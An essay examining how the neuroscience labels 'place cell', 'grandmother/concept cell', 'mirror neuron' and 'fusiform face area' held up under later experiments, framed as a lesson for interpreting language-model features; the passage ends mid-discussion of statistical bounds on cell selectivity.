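# How the named functions of mirror neurons, grandmother cells, face-selective regions and place cells held up under new tests, and what follows for labelling attention heads and features

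## Four labels and the observations that earned them

Neuroscientists often name a cell or brain region after whatever first made it respond. "Place cells" in the rat's hippocampus fire when the animal is in a particular spot. "Mirror neurons" in monkeys fire both when the monkey grasps something and when it watches someone else do so. "Grandmother cell" began as a joke about a neuron for one's own grandmother, but researchers later recorded cells in epilepsy patients that looked much like one. The "fusiform face area" is a patch on the underside of the human brain that responds more to faces than to other objects. Each of these labels attributes a function to a cell or region. Researchers who study the insides of language models now assign the same kind of label on similar evidence, but the neuroscience labels have had decades more testing.

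A label can carry up to three claims, and it helps to pull them apart before looking at any data. The response claim is that the unit responds to X: this hippocampal cell fires when the rat is at one end of the platform. The exclusivity claim is that the unit responds to X and to nothing else: this neuron fires to Jennifer Aniston and to no other person or thing. The role claim is about use. It holds that the system uses the unit's response to do something, for example that a monkey understands what another animal is doing by means of its mirror neurons. A name like "face area" blurs all this, so evidence that a region responds to faces easily passes for evidence that it responds only to faces, or that people need it in order to see them. (Later tests split the four cases along these lines.)

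### What a recording measures

A neuron signals with spikes, brief electrical pulses of roughly constant size that vary in number and timing. To count them, an experimenter lowers a very thin metal electrode into the tissue until the tip is close enough to a cell to pick up its pulses. This is routine in animals, but in people it happens almost only when surgeons have a medical reason to implant electrodes, typically to find where a patient's epileptic seizures begin. Rey, Ison and colleagues (2014), in *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, describe the usual arrangement, in which a bundle of wires, each 40 micrometres wide, sticks out a few millimetres beyond the tip of the clinical electrode. The doctors decide where the electrode goes, so the scientists can record only from cells that happen to be near it.

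One wire usually picks up several neurons, which researchers tell apart by the shape of their spikes, a procedure called spike sorting. In one 16-minute recording, Rey and colleagues detected 17,439 spikes on a single wire, and together these spikes showed no clear response to the pictures on the screen. Sorting showed that a cell that had produced 4% of the spikes responded strongly to a picture of Vladimir Putin, and another that had produced 1% responded strongly to one of the Taj Mahal. When the shapes are too similar to separate, researchers report a few cells together as a "multi-unit". The term "unit" covers both single cells and multi-units.

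A cell's firing rate is its number of spikes per second, and its baseline is the rate when nothing relevant is going on. Tuning is how the rate changes as the experimenter varies something. For example, a cell in the visual cortex may fire fastest when shown a vertical edge and more slowly as the edge tilts. Selectivity is how much more strongly a unit responds to one class of stimuli than to the others tested. It therefore depends on the stimulus set (the things the experimenter showed), which is always a small sample of what the animal or patient could have seen.

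Whether a cell "responds" also depends on the threshold researchers choose. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) counted a response to a picture only if the cell fired at least two spikes between 300 and 1,000 milliseconds after the picture appeared, and only if that count exceeded the baseline mean plus five standard deviations. For their best-known cell, the baseline mean was 0.02 spikes and the mean plus five standard deviations was 0.82. This strict rule keeps out flukes, but it also classes weak, reliable responses as no response.

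Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) is much less precise. It measures neurons only indirectly, through blood oxygen levels that rise and fall with local activity. It also pools their activity, typically tracking the power consumption of a few million cells, according to Scientific American's *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept*, a 2013 article by three of the scientists behind the 2005 recordings. Suppose the signal from a patch of cortex doubles when faces appear, and treat the signal, for simplicity, as the average firing rate. Every cell in the patch may have doubled its rate, or a fifth of the cells may have gone up sixfold while the rest stayed the same. The scan would look the same in both cases, so a label based on fMRI applies to the region, and extending it to the cells requires further evidence.

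### Place cells

The hippocampus is a curled structure deep in the temporal lobe. Rats with damage to it do badly in mazes and fail to notice changes in their surroundings, and in the late 1960s nobody knew why. To find out, John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky, at University College London, recorded from single cells. *The hippocampus as a spatial map* (O'Keefe and Dostrovsky, 1971) reports on 76 units from 23 rats that could move about on a platform of 24 by 36 centimetres, with a white curtain on three sides and a view of the laboratory on the fourth. They recorded each unit while the rat ate, drank, groomed, slept and sometimes pressed a bar for food. They also tested responses to clicks, whistles, moving lights, smells and touches all over the body.

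Eight of the 76 units fired only, or most strongly, when the rat was in one part of the platform and facing one way. Of the others, 21 followed the rat's movements and 14 followed its arousal or attention. Two were related to what the rat expected, and one of these fired when the rat sniffed at its own water dish but not at another. The remaining 31 gave no response that the experimenters could interpret, and 15 of those stayed almost silent despite what the paper calls "considerable, and sometimes drastic" attempts to make them fire.

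The clearest of the eight cells responded to more than the rat's position. It fired only when the rat faced one of two neighbouring directions while a hand held it lightly but firmly across the back. It did not fire when the rat was in the right position without the hand, when the grip was looser and round the trunk, or when the lights were off. A second cell, a hundredth of a millimetre away, fired to any moving visual stimulus, but only while the rat was within a certain range of positions, except for a weak response elsewhere when the rat was highly aroused. Several of the cells O'Keefe and Dostrovsky recorded therefore responded to a place combined with a direction and with some touch or sight. Three of the eight were closer to the later textbook description, with a spontaneous firing rate that peaked in one part of the platform.

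They also tried to find out which cues the cells' firing depended on. They rotated the platform, switched off noisy fans and darkened parts of the view, with little success. Two units lost their preference for a place after drastic changes such as removing the curtain, but the rats then began exploring as though they were somewhere new. The researchers suspected, but said they had not proved, that several cues were each sufficient, so removing any one made no difference.

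From this they drew a large role claim, that the hippocampus provides the rest of the brain with "a spatial reference map" and that losing this map accounts for most or all of the deficits in rats without a hippocampus. Eight cells are little evidence for such a theory, and the paper's subtitle calls the evidence preliminary. *The hippocampus as a spatial map* makes no exclusivity claim (it describes the eight units with the words "solely or maximally") and doesn't use the term "place cell". O'Keefe wrote of "place units" in a longer study in 1976. Within a few years he and the psychologist Lynn Nadel had extended the map theory to humans, with spatial maps in one hemisphere and maps of meaning, which would support language, in the other. In 2014, 43 years after the first paper, O'Keefe shared the Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine with May-Britt Moser and Edvard Moser for discovering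 cells that make up "a positioning system in the brain".

### Grandmother cells, gnostic units and concept cells

The label "grandmother cell" came decades before the data. In 1969 the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin told students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about a fictional Russian neurosurgeon, Akakhi Akakhievitch, whose patient wanted to be rid of his overbearing mother. The surgeon found and removed the brain cells that represented her. In the version in *The Value of Failure in Science* (Barwich, 2019), the patient still knew what a mother was but had lost every association with his own. The surgeon was pleased with this and moved on to grandmothers.

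Accounts of Lettvin's story differ on how many cells the neurosurgeon removed. In Quanta Magazine's *Concept Cells Help Your Brain Abstract Information and Build Memories*, he deletes one. In a Scientific American article by three scientists, he removes several thousand, and they add that Lettvin was illustrating the idea that about 18,000 neurons could be enough for any one thought or memory. The difference matters because "grandmother cell" came to mean one neuron per concept, which is easy to ridicule, while the longer version of the story is about a small population.

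Lettvin was making fun of a hypothesis that other people held seriously. At about the same time, the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had independently proposed "gnostic units", cells that each stand for one familiar thing and are grouped in "gnostic fields". Barwich explains that this was tempting in the 1960s because physiologists had found that cells respond selectively, that cells with similar selectivity cluster together, and that the features they respond to become more complex from one stage of the visual system to the next. Cells for edges feed cells for shapes, and if the series continued far enough, it would reach a cell for a table or a particular person. The opposite view, which Charles Sherrington in 1940 called "a millionfold democracy", was that perceiving anything takes the joint activity of huge numbers of cells, none of which means much alone. This would now be called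 a population code, in which cells together carry information that nobody could read from one of them.

The idea of a grandmother cell is very hard to refute because, as Barwich also points out, nobody ever settled what one would be. It might respond to my grandmother or to grandmothers in general, and to her face alone or also to her voice and the smell of her cooking.

Recordings from eight epilepsy patients in Los Angeles revived the idea of the grandmother cell. In a morning session, Quian Quiroga and colleagues showed each patient about 94 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects, each six times for one second, and looked for any that made a unit respond. A few hours later they showed three to eight different views of each subject that had produced a response, mixed in with other pictures. Across 21 sessions they recorded 993 units, 132 of which responded to at least one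 picture. Those 132 were very selective, responding on average to 2.8% of the pictures.

A now-famous cell in one patient's left hippocampus fired to all seven pictures that showed the actress Jennifer Aniston alone, averaging nearly five spikes between 300 and 600 milliseconds after the picture appeared. None of the other 80 pictures the patient saw drew a significant response. The researchers measured this selectivity with the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve, which amounts to the chance that a randomly chosen Aniston picture draws more spikes than a randomly chosen other one. The cell scored 1.00, meaning it separated the two groups perfectly, whereas a score of 0.5 would mean it could not separate them. As a check, the researchers computed the same figure for 99 random sets of seven pictures, and none scored as high.

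The cell did not respond to pictures of Aniston together with the actor Brad Pitt. The analysis counted those pictures among the "others", so the lack of response helped produce the perfect score of 1.00. Counting them as pictures of Aniston would have lowered the score. The paper reports the lack of response openly and describes it as interesting. But the score applies to "Jennifer Aniston alone in the picture", which is slightly different from the label the cell became known by.

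Other cells are better evidence of a response to something abstract. One unit, in a different patient, fired to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her, to her dressed as Catwoman (though not to other Catwomen) and to her written name. These share no visual feature. A multi-unit fired to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, but the patient took both buildings for the Sydney Opera House, so the response to both doesn't show a lack of selectivity. In all, 51 of the 132 responsive units responded consistently across different views of the same person, building, animal or object, and eight responded to a person or object and also to its name.

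Quian Quiroga and colleagues claimed that the neurons responded to particular individuals or objects, but wrote that they did not mean to imply neurons "coding uniquely for discrete percepts". Eight of the 51 consistent units had responded to two different individuals, or to an individual and an object. In half an hour with a patient, they could show only a tiny fraction of the possible images. And if each cell responded to just one of all the people and things in the world, they would have been unlikely to find it with a hundred pictures. They also suggested that such an abstract response might be important for storing long-term memories.

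By 2013 three of the researchers were making a firmer claim about the cell's role, arguing in Scientific American that the Aniston cell was not needed for recognising the actress but was critical for forming new memories about her. Quian Quiroga, who disliked being "the Jennifer Aniston neuron guy", pushed for the name "concept cell", which Quanta Magazine reports caught on after a 2012 paper. A concept cell is a neuron in the human medial temporal lobe (the hippocampus and its surroundings) that responds to a person, place or thing across different pictures and its written or spoken name. Popular accounts continued to present the stronger idea that a single cell stores a single concept. This idea appears in the headline of the 2013 article, although the text explains why the three researchers doubt it.

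### Mirror neurons

Area F5 is part of the macaque premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements. Giacomo Rizzolatti's laboratory in Parma already knew that many F5 cells fire when a monkey grasps, holds or tears something. In 1992 the group first reported that some of these cells also fire when the monkey watches an experimenter do such things. *Action recognition in the premotor cortex* (Gallese, Fadiga and colleagues, 1996) gives the detailed account. The group recorded 532 F5 neurons in two monkeys and found 92 that responded both when the monkey acted and when it watched, which they called mirror neurons.

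The stimuli were actions performed live. An experimenter presented food to the monkey, put it on a surface, picked it up, handled it and gave it to a colleague. To find out what triggered the cells, the experimenters also mimed a grasp, used pliers or forceps in place of fingers, moved the hand and the food at the same time but apart from each other, waved and made threatening gestures. The cells responded to a hand, or sometimes a mouth, acting on an object. They did not respond to food alone, a face or a waving arm. A mimed grasp or a grasp with pliers drew a weak response or none. Fifty-one of the 92 cells responded to the sight of only one of the actions tested, most often grasping.

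The name "mirror neuron" suggests that a cell responds to the same action whether the monkey performs it or watches it. For most of these cells, that is only roughly true. Gallese and colleagues found that the performed and watched actions were clearly related in 92% of the cells, but matched strictly, down to the type of grip, in about 30%.

The experiments gave decent evidence against the obvious simpler explanation, that the cells fire because a monkey that sees food picked up gets ready to pick it up too. The cells stopped firing when the tray of food moved towards the monkey, when preparation should have been increasing, and started again once the monkey reached out. The monkey's hand muscles were inactive while it watched. None of 49 cells in the primary motor cortex, which controls the movement itself, fired when the monkey saw an action.

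Gallese and colleagues described names like "grasping neurons" as descriptive and "neutral as far as their function is concerned". In the discussion, however, they proposed that the cells may be involved in "understanding" actions. By this they meant only recognising that an individual is performing an action, telling it apart from similar ones, and using the information to act appropriately. A companion paper from the same group, *Premotor cortex and the recognition of motor actions* (1996), makes a stronger claim, placing the cells "at the basis of the understanding of motor events". Both papers also suggest a connection with speech. F5 probably corresponds to part of Broca's area, a human region long linked to language, and Gallese and colleagues were "tempted to speculate" that similar cells there help people perceive the speech sounds of others.

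Outsiders also enlarged the label a great deal. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists proposals that mirror neurons underlie empathy, imitation and the syntax of language and music, along with the "broken mirror" hypothesis of 2006, which traced the social difficulties of autistic people to a faulty mirror system. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *What Else Is Happening to the Mirror Neurons?*, recount that the neurologist V. S. Ramachandran said mirror neurons would do for psychology what DNA had done for biology. Their count of journal articles on the subject peaks at 307 in 2013. By then someone had called mirror neurons "the most hyped concept in neuroscience", a phrase that Kilner and Lemon (2013), in *What We Know Currently about Mirror Neurons*, repeat with the qualifier "rightly or wrongly". This expansion came largely from the word "understanding", which most readers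 take to mean more than Gallese and colleagues had defined it to mean, and very little of it came from new tests of the 92 cells.

### Face cells and the fusiform face area

Konorski had guessed that some gnostic fields would deal with faces, and later recordings supported him. In the late 1960s and early 1970s Charles Gross and colleagues recorded from the macaque's inferotemporal cortex, the last purely visual stage in the brain's pathway for identifying objects. They found cells selective for very complex shapes, including one that responded best to the silhouette of a monkey's hand. In 1982 David Perrett, Edmund Rolls and Woodburne Caan described at least 48 face cells among 497 neurons from a nearby groove in the temporal lobe of three monkeys. These cells responded two to ten times as strongly to faces, human or monkey, as to gratings, simple shapes or solid objects, and mostly continued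 to do so when the face changed in size or colour. Many responded less to a profile. Some depended on the eyes and others on the mouth or the hair, so the label "face cell" already covered cells that responded to different parts of a face.

In humans, the face-selective label came from fMRI. In 1997 Nancy Kanwisher, Josh McDermott and Marvin Chun scanned 15 people while they looked at faces and common objects. In 12 of them, a patch of the fusiform gyrus, a ridge on the underside of the temporal lobe, was significantly more active for faces. That comparison alone is weak evidence, because faces differ from spoons and cars in many ways. They are alive, they attract attention, and telling them apart requires noticing small differences. So the researchers used the comparison only to locate the patch in each person, then ran new comparisons within it. The patch responded more to intact two-tone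 faces than to scrambled ones, and more to front views of faces than to front views of houses. In a second group, it responded more to faces with the hair hidden than to human hands, even when the volunteers had to match successive pictures, which made them attend to hands as closely as to faces.

Each comparison was meant to rule out a rival label. If the patch responded to living things or human bodies in general, it should have responded as strongly to hands as to faces. If attention explained the effect, the difference should have disappeared in the matching task. This design is better than testing a region on the same contrast used to find it, and it follows the same logic as the separate morning and afternoon sessions with the epilepsy patients. Based on these tests, Kanwisher and colleagues named the region the fusiform face area and concluded that it is selectively involved in perceiving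 faces. Their title goes further and calls it a module specialised for face perception, which is a role claim. Clinical researchers soon adopted the label and looked to the region to explain why many autistic people find faces hard to tell apart.

The scans measured the difference between the patch's average responses to faces and to objects. The patch also responded to objects, though less strongly, so from the start a claim that it was exclusively for faces could have meant at most that its response to objects had no function. Comparing signal strengths cannot show whether that is true.

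### How each claim can fail

A response claim fails when X stops driving the unit. Usually the first recording was correct, but the unit responds to X only under a condition that also held during that recording. O'Keefe and Dostrovsky's clearest cell responded to the rat's position only when a hand was on the rat's back, which they discovered because they also tested the position without the hand. If they had held the rat at every spot on every trial, they couldn't have known. Similarly, the Aniston cell is silent when she is pictured beside Brad Pitt. Such a test generally leaves a narrower response claim that states its conditions.

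One good example of something else driving the unit disproves an exclusivity claim, but such a claim is hard to confirm. If a cell responds to one in every hundred things a person knows, and the person sees 80 of those things chosen at random, the chance that the cell responds to none of them is 0.99^80, or about 45%. A cell with dozens or hundreds of triggers could therefore look exclusive in an ordinary session, and lengthening the list of pictures only slowly improves the odds of finding another trigger. Disproving exclusivity leaves the response claim intact, because a neuron that fires to two actresses still fires to each of them.

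A claim about a unit's role fails if removing the unit changes nothing, or changes something other than the function its label names. But if thousands of cells share a job, destroying one will make no visible difference, so a null result counts against the role of that cell and not of the population. In the longer version of Lettvin's story, the surgeon accordingly removes several thousand cells.

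None of the founding experiments tested a role claim by removing the labelled cells. O'Keefe and Dostrovsky's map theory relied on how rats behave after losing the hippocampus, and the memory theory of concept cells relies on patients with damage to the medial temporal lobe. Both kinds of evidence concern a whole structure rather than the few cells in it that were given the label. Gallese and colleagues did pass current through their electrodes in F5, which moved the monkey's wrist and fingers, but they used this to confirm that they were in the right area. They did not test whether a monkey without its mirror neurons would still recognize a grasp.

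## Mirror neurons shown simpler stimuli and new pairings

Gallese and colleagues had shown that mirror neurons respond to actions, but had only proposed that they help a monkey understand them. Over the next decade, the same laboratory in Parma tried to support this proposal with better recordings. Their reasoning was roughly that a monkey knows what its own grasp is for, so if seeing another individual's grasp activates the same cells, the monkey can recognise what that individual is trying to do. This works only if the cells respond to the goal of the action and not just to the look of a moving hand, so the group set out to distinguish these two possibilities.

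### Hidden grasps, ripping paper and a container

If a cell responds to the goal of an action, it should fire even when the monkey can't see the hand grasp the object, provided the monkey can work out what is happening. Umiltà, Kohler and colleagues tested this in *I Know What You Are Doing* (2001). An experimenter reached for an object while an opaque screen hid the last part of the movement. Of the 37 mirror neurons tested in every condition, 19 still fired when the screen hid the grasp, seven of them as strongly as when the monkey could see the whole movement. The average activity of the 37 cells was also higher after the hand had disappeared than while it was still approaching, which would be odd if the visible reach had triggered it.

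The best evidence comes from trials in which the experimenter mimed the grasp behind the screen with no object there. In the cells that Umiltà and colleagues show in detail, the response almost vanished in these trials. The monkey saw the same thing during real and mimed grasps, and the recorded paths of the hand were nearly identical, so the difference must have come from what the monkey knew about the object. Still, 18 of the 37 cells did not respond to the hidden grasp, so the result covers about half of the sample.

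Kohler, Keysers and colleagues (2002), in *Hearing Sounds, Understanding Actions*, tested whether mirror neurons respond to the sound of an action the monkey cannot see. They recorded 497 F5 neurons in three monkeys and found 63 that fired both when the monkey performed an action and when it heard the sound of that action, usually a peanut breaking or paper ripping. Other sounds, such as loud noises and animal calls, had no significant effect on 27 of the 32 cells they checked. In a closer test of 33 cells with two actions each, 22 were selective for the same action whether the monkey saw it or heard it. The researchers concluded that such cells code "the meaning of actions". The experiment rules out a purely visual trigger, since the cells fired at sound alone. But a monkey hears a peanut break every time it breaks one, and a cell could come to fire at a familiar sound without representing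 what the sound means.

The most ambitious of these experiments was about intentions. *Parietal Lobe* (Fogassi, Ferrari and colleagues, 2005) recorded from the inferior parietal lobule, a region further back in the brain with direct connections to the premotor cortex. Monkeys grasped food and ate it, or grasped food or an object and put it in a container. Of 165 cells active during grasping, 106 fired at different rates depending on what the monkey would do next. Speed might have explained the difference, because the monkeys reached slightly faster when they were going to eat, with a peak wrist speed of 68.4 centimetres per second against 62.8 for placing. The researchers therefore moved the container next to the monkey's mouth, which made placing the faster movement, at 74.8. All 18 cells tested this way kept their original preference.

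The monkeys then watched an experimenter grasp to eat and grasp to place. Of 41 mirror neurons, 31 fired differently for the two, and did so before the experimenter's next movement began. In 16 of the 19 cells that Fogassi and colleagues compared, the preference was the same whether the monkey acted or watched. The researchers concluded that the cells allow the monkey to understand the experimenter's intentions, which I think is a stronger claim than the data support.

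The container was in view only when the experimenter was going to use it, so the monkey could see which kind of trial it was. Fogassi and colleagues reasonably treat the container as the clue from which the monkey infers the intention, but a cell whose response to a grasp simply changes when a container is present would produce the same results without any inference about intention.

### What "understanding" could mean

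Whether such results show understanding depends on how it is defined. Thompson, Bird and Catmur (2019), in *Conceptualizing and testing action understanding*, found three definitions in the literature. Action identification means recognising an action from the arrangement of the body parts, such as a finger and thumb closing in a precision grip. Goal identification means recognising the immediate aim that different actions share, such as getting hold of a peanut, whether by hand or by mouth. Intention identification means inferring the mental state behind the action, such as wanting to eat the peanut.

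The 1996 definition, roughly telling an action apart from similar ones and using that distinction, is closest to action identification. By 2005 the Parma group was writing about intentions. Thompson and colleagues conclude that some evidence fits the idea that mirror neurons contribute to action identification, but that there is little evidence that they contribute to the other two. Intentions are a particular problem for any cell that responds to a movement, because the same movement can serve several intentions. As Press, Heyes and Kilner (2010) point out in *Learning to understand others' actions*, somebody who raises a hand in the street may be hailing a taxi or swatting a wasp.

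Defenders of the role claim have also proposed a narrower version of it. *The functional role of the parieto-frontal mirror circuit*, a 2010 review, accepts that there are several ways to understand what others do, but holds that only the mirror mechanism provides understanding "from the inside". This version is harder to refute and to test. A monkey that could not identify actions would make mistakes, but it is unclear what mistakes a monkey would make if it understood actions only from the outside.

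### An ellipse in place of a hand

All these definitions assume that the cells respond to actions. In the 1996 recordings, the cells responded only when the monkey saw a hand or mouth acting on an object. De Schrijver, Decramer and Janssen (2024), in *Simple visual stimuli are sufficient to drive responses in action observation*, tested how much of that scene is needed for a response. They implanted grids of 96 electrodes in four macaques, in F5c, the part of F5 where mirror neurons were first found. The electrodes were fixed, so the researchers could not move them to look for cells that responded well.

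In the first task, 346 neurons fired more when the monkeys reached for one of three identical spheres and pulled it. The monkeys then watched videos of a human or monkey hand doing the same thing while keeping their eyes on a red dot. Of these neurons, 213 (62%) also responded to at least one of the videos. By the usual criterion these are mirror neurons, but De Schrijver and colleagues call them "action observation/execution neurons" to avoid implying a role in recognising actions.

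The responses to the videos were already a little strange for cells that supposedly represent an action. Most of the 213 cells fired in a short burst at one moment, most often when the hand was close to the object. Only 2% distinguished a hand that grasped the sphere from one that only touched it.

Next, the researchers replaced the hand with an ellipse made by scrambling the image of the monkey's hand. The ellipse moved towards the object along the same path and at the same speed as the hand, but did not interact with it. Of the 213 neurons, 158 (74%) reached at least half of their peak firing rate for the hand, and 48% reached more than 70% of it. Finally, the researchers scrambled the background too, which left no object to move towards. Only 13 of the 158 neurons responded differently to the two backgrounds, and about eight would do so by chance at the 5% significance level the researchers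 used.

The ellipse is a good control because it keeps the path and timing of the movement and removes nearly everything else. It has no fingers and cannot grasp, and on the scrambled background it has no target, so a response that represented the action or its goal should disappear. Many earlier controls changed several things at once. For instance, a waving arm lacks a goal but also moves differently from a grasping one, so if a cell does not respond to it, either difference could be the reason.

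Umiltà and colleagues did match the movement when they compared real and mimed grasps, and their example cells did not respond to the mime. This is hard to reconcile with cells that fire to an ellipse. Later studies found that most mirror neurons do respond to movements without an object, but less strongly, as Chatzimichail, Paschalidis and colleagues (2026) recount in *Dynamic population coding of kinematic structure across executed and observed actions*. Part of the disagreement may therefore come from different thresholds. A cell that fires half as much to an ellipse as to a hand counts among the 158, but an experimenter looking for differences would call the same cell selective for hands.

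Results also depend on which cells researchers select. In 2016 Caggiano and colleagues reported that mirror neurons are tuned to whether one object appears to cause another to move. But they had included only neurons that distinguished movement towards a target from movement away from it, and De Schrijver and colleagues found that very few neurons in their own sample did this. The 2016 result may be correct for the neurons it covers and still be weak evidence about the typical mirror neuron.

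The monkeys may have learned to associate the ellipse with the hand, since the videos alternated within each session. De Schrijver and colleagues can't entirely exclude this, but one monkey had never seen the ellipse before the recordings began, and some of its cells responded to the ellipse in the first session. Small movements of the monkey's own arm could also explain the responses, but in a session with muscle recordings from one animal, none of 12 cells followed the muscle activity.

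The other 55 of the 213 cells, about a quarter, fell short of the halfway mark. Some of them may respond specifically to meaningful actions, but most also responded somewhat to the ellipse and fired in the same short bursts. Nobody has checked whether a bar or a sphere would evoke a stronger response. Confirming the original label for these cells would take tests with more stimuli.

For most of the cells, the response claim holds in a wider form (the cell fires when the monkey sees a hand, or something else, moving in a certain way), but the exclusivity claim fails. De Schrijver and colleagues suggest that these cells instead signal where the monkey's own hand is relative to the object while it is reaching. This fits cells that fire around the moment of contact, but this role is also inferred from recordings, so it needs the same kind of causal test as the role it would replace.

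### Goals, movements and population codes

The ellipse results support kinematic coding, in which cells follow the movement itself, including the wrist's position and speed, and how far the fingers are open. Kinematic coding is hard to distinguish from goal coding because people and animals often move slightly differently when their goals differ. Chatzimichail and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 70.9% of neurons in the ventral premotor cortex were selective for the type of grip and only 12.8% exclusively for the goal, so the two kinds of information evidently coexist.

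The original idea also requires congruence, meaning that a cell's pattern of responses across different actions is similar whether the monkey performs or watches them. This requirement has held up poorly in single cells. Zhao and Schieber (2025), in *Progressively shifting patterns of co-modulation among premotor cortex neurons*, note that in many studies roughly half or more of the mirror neurons were not congruent, and that the proportion that were may be no higher than chance.

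Chatzimichail and colleagues therefore looked for a match in the population. They recorded 433 neurons in the premotor cortex of macaques while the animals used four different grips on four objects or watched an experimenter do so. Of these, 285 were active in both conditions, and 240 of those had enough trials to analyse. The researchers ranked each cell's responses to the four grips and compared the rankings for doing and watching over the course of the movement. By this measure, 67 of the 240 cells (28%) were congruent.

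They then trained a statistical classifier to guess the grip from the firing of many cells in one condition, doing or watching, and tested it on the other. It worked in both directions, from the middle of the movement until the end of the hold. So the population contains information about the grip in a form that is partly the same for doing and watching, but the overlap is limited. The ten main patterns of joint activity during watching accounted for 67.2% of the variation in firing during watching, but only 26.7% during doing.

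These results only partly support the original idea of a direct match, in which watching a grasp evokes the activity of making it, and the degree of support depends on the method of comparison. When the classifier used the firing rates directly, it succeeded only because of the 67 congruent cells, and an equal number of incongruent cells contributed nothing. The incongruent cells contributed only after the researchers applied canonical correlation analysis, which finds one weighted combination of cells during doing and another during watching such that the two vary together. Even then, their accuracy was lower than that of the congruent cells. This shows that the relations between the four grips are similar in the two conditions, but because the weights differ, a brain area that used this similarity would have to weight the same cells differently when the monkey was watching.

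Zhao and Schieber found a similar mixture in three monkeys but emphasized the differences. The combinations of cells that distinguished the four movements mostly differed between doing and watching, although canonical correlation could partly align them.

Chatzimichail and colleagues could also predict the position and speed of the hand's wrist, thumb and index finger from the population activity of the mirror neurons, and could predict that activity from the movement. But neurons that were active only when the monkey itself moved were just as closely related to the kinematics, so this relation doesn't distinguish mirror neurons from them.

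There are two other reasons for caution. Each object was paired with only one grip, so some of the apparent information about grips could be information about objects, although the researchers give several arguments against this. They also recorded the movements and the neurons in separate sessions, so they could relate the two only on average, not trial by trial.

### Recordings from two people

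In *Hierarchical and Context-Dependent Encoding of Actions in Human Posterior Parietal and Motor Cortex*, Bougou, Gamez and colleagues (2025) studied two people with tetraplegia who had electrode grids in the hand area of the motor cortex and in the superior parietal lobule. The participants intended to lift, slide or rotate something with one hand, or watched a video of the same action.

Single units in the motor cortex showed little mirroring. Across the three grids there, 318 units responded to intending, watching or both, and only 41 (13%) responded to both. In the parietal cortex, by contrast, 76 units responded to both in one participant and 61 in the other, and many of them distinguished between the actions in the same way in both conditions. Almost all the first participant's units were multi-units, however, so some of the apparent mirroring there could come from neighbouring cells,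 one active during intending and the other during watching.

Bougou and colleagues also measured fast fluctuations in the electrical field around each electrode, which reflect the activity of many more cells. By this measure, every channel in the motor cortex responded to watching as well as to intending. Signals that pool many cells, including fMRI, can therefore suggest mirroring even where few of the recorded units show it.

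In a further experiment with one participant, the parietal response depended on the task. The participant intended one action while a video showed another. When the video was irrelevant, the researchers found no trace of its content in any of the areas. When the participant had to answer a question about the video afterwards, parietal units distinguished between the actions on the screen, but the motor cortex still did not. If mirroring were automatic, the instruction should have made no difference. The comparison with monkeys is inexact because the participants could not carry out the movements and the electrodes were not in the human counterpart of F5.

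### Training people to mirror the wrong finger

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes developed the associative account of how mirror neurons acquire their responses. On this account, cells that respond to the sight of actions at first have only weak and haphazard connections to cells that produce actions. When a baby watches its own hand close on a toy, a cell for the sight and a cell for the movement are active together, and their connection strengthens. Eventually the sight alone activates the motor cell, which has become a mirror neuron. People can't see their own facial expressions directly, so the experience that links sight and movement has to come from mirrors or from other people, such as adults who imitate infants.

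If this is right, unusual experience should produce unusual mirror neurons. Catmur, Walsh and Heyes (2007), in *Sensorimotor Learning Configures the Human Mirror System*, tested this prediction with magnetic pulses over the motor cortex, which make the hand muscles twitch. Normally the muscle that moves the index finger twitches more strongly while a person watches an index finger move, and the same holds for the little finger. The researchers chose the 16 of 44 people who showed this most clearly and divided them into two groups. One group practised making the movement they saw, while the other spent 864 trials moving the index finger whenever they saw a little finger move, and vice versa.

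A day later the second group's response had reversed, and seeing a little finger move now had a larger effect on the index finger's muscle. The first group's response had not changed. Both groups had seen and made the same movements equally often, so only the pairing can explain the difference. The effect could have shrunk on the second measurement because participants were chosen for a strong initial effect, but it should then have shrunk in both groups. The main weaknesses are the small sample and the reliance on muscle twitches, which are an indirect measure and don't show which cells changed.

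Later work partly addressed the second problem. Press, Heyes and Kilner describe a scanning experiment in which people learned to lift a foot when they saw a hand lift, and to lift a hand when they saw a foot lift. Parts of their premotor and parietal cortex responded more to feet, while the same parts responded more to hands in people with ordinary training. Press, Catmur and colleagues (2012), in *fMRI Evidence of 'Mirror' Responses to Geometric Shapes*, reported mirror responses to shapes after training that paired the shapes with hand actions.

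The associative account also explains the Parma experiments differently. Catmur and colleagues point out that a hand moving towards an object has nearly always preceded a grasp, so the approach alone could activate the learned link when a screen hides the grasp. They add that no monkey could have an innate response to the sound of ripping paper. The ellipse is harder for this account to explain, because De Schrijver's monkeys had not practised any action with it. Perhaps it resembles the monkey's own reaching hand closely enough to activate an existing link, but nobody has tested this.

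The neuroscientist Gregory Hickok took the training results as evidence against the claim that mirror neurons have a role in understanding actions. He argued that people whose mirror responses have reversed presumably don't mistake an index finger for a little finger, so mirror neurons can't be what they use to tell the two apart. Press, Heyes and Kilner replied that this argument depended on an untested assumption, since no study had measured how well people understood actions after such training. They also argued that the origin of the cells doesn't settle their function. Learned links could still help an observer predict which movements would follow from a suspected goal, compare the prediction with what the other person does, and revise the guess about the goal.

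This reply shows that learned mirror neurons could contribute to understanding, just as reading is useful even though people have to learn it. It does not show that they do contribute. *What Happened to Mirror Neurons?*, a later review by Heyes and Catmur, concludes from brain stimulation, patient studies and scans that mirror areas help people distinguish types of grip but do not help them infer intentions.

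## Concept cells tested with more pictures, and estimates for pictures never shown

Most mirror neurons turned out to fire to something much simpler than a grasp. The difficulty with concept cells is more basic, because patients know thousands of people and things, and experimenters can show them only about a hundred. The Aniston cell did not respond to the 80 other pictures its patient saw, but the claim that it responds only to Aniston also covers every picture the patient was not shown.

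### What silence to 90 pictures rules out

Suppose a cell responds to a fraction p of everything a person knows, and an experimenter shows the person n of those things, picked at random. The chance that the cell responds to none of them is (1 − p)^n. If the cell does respond to none, the 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so np is about 3 and the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

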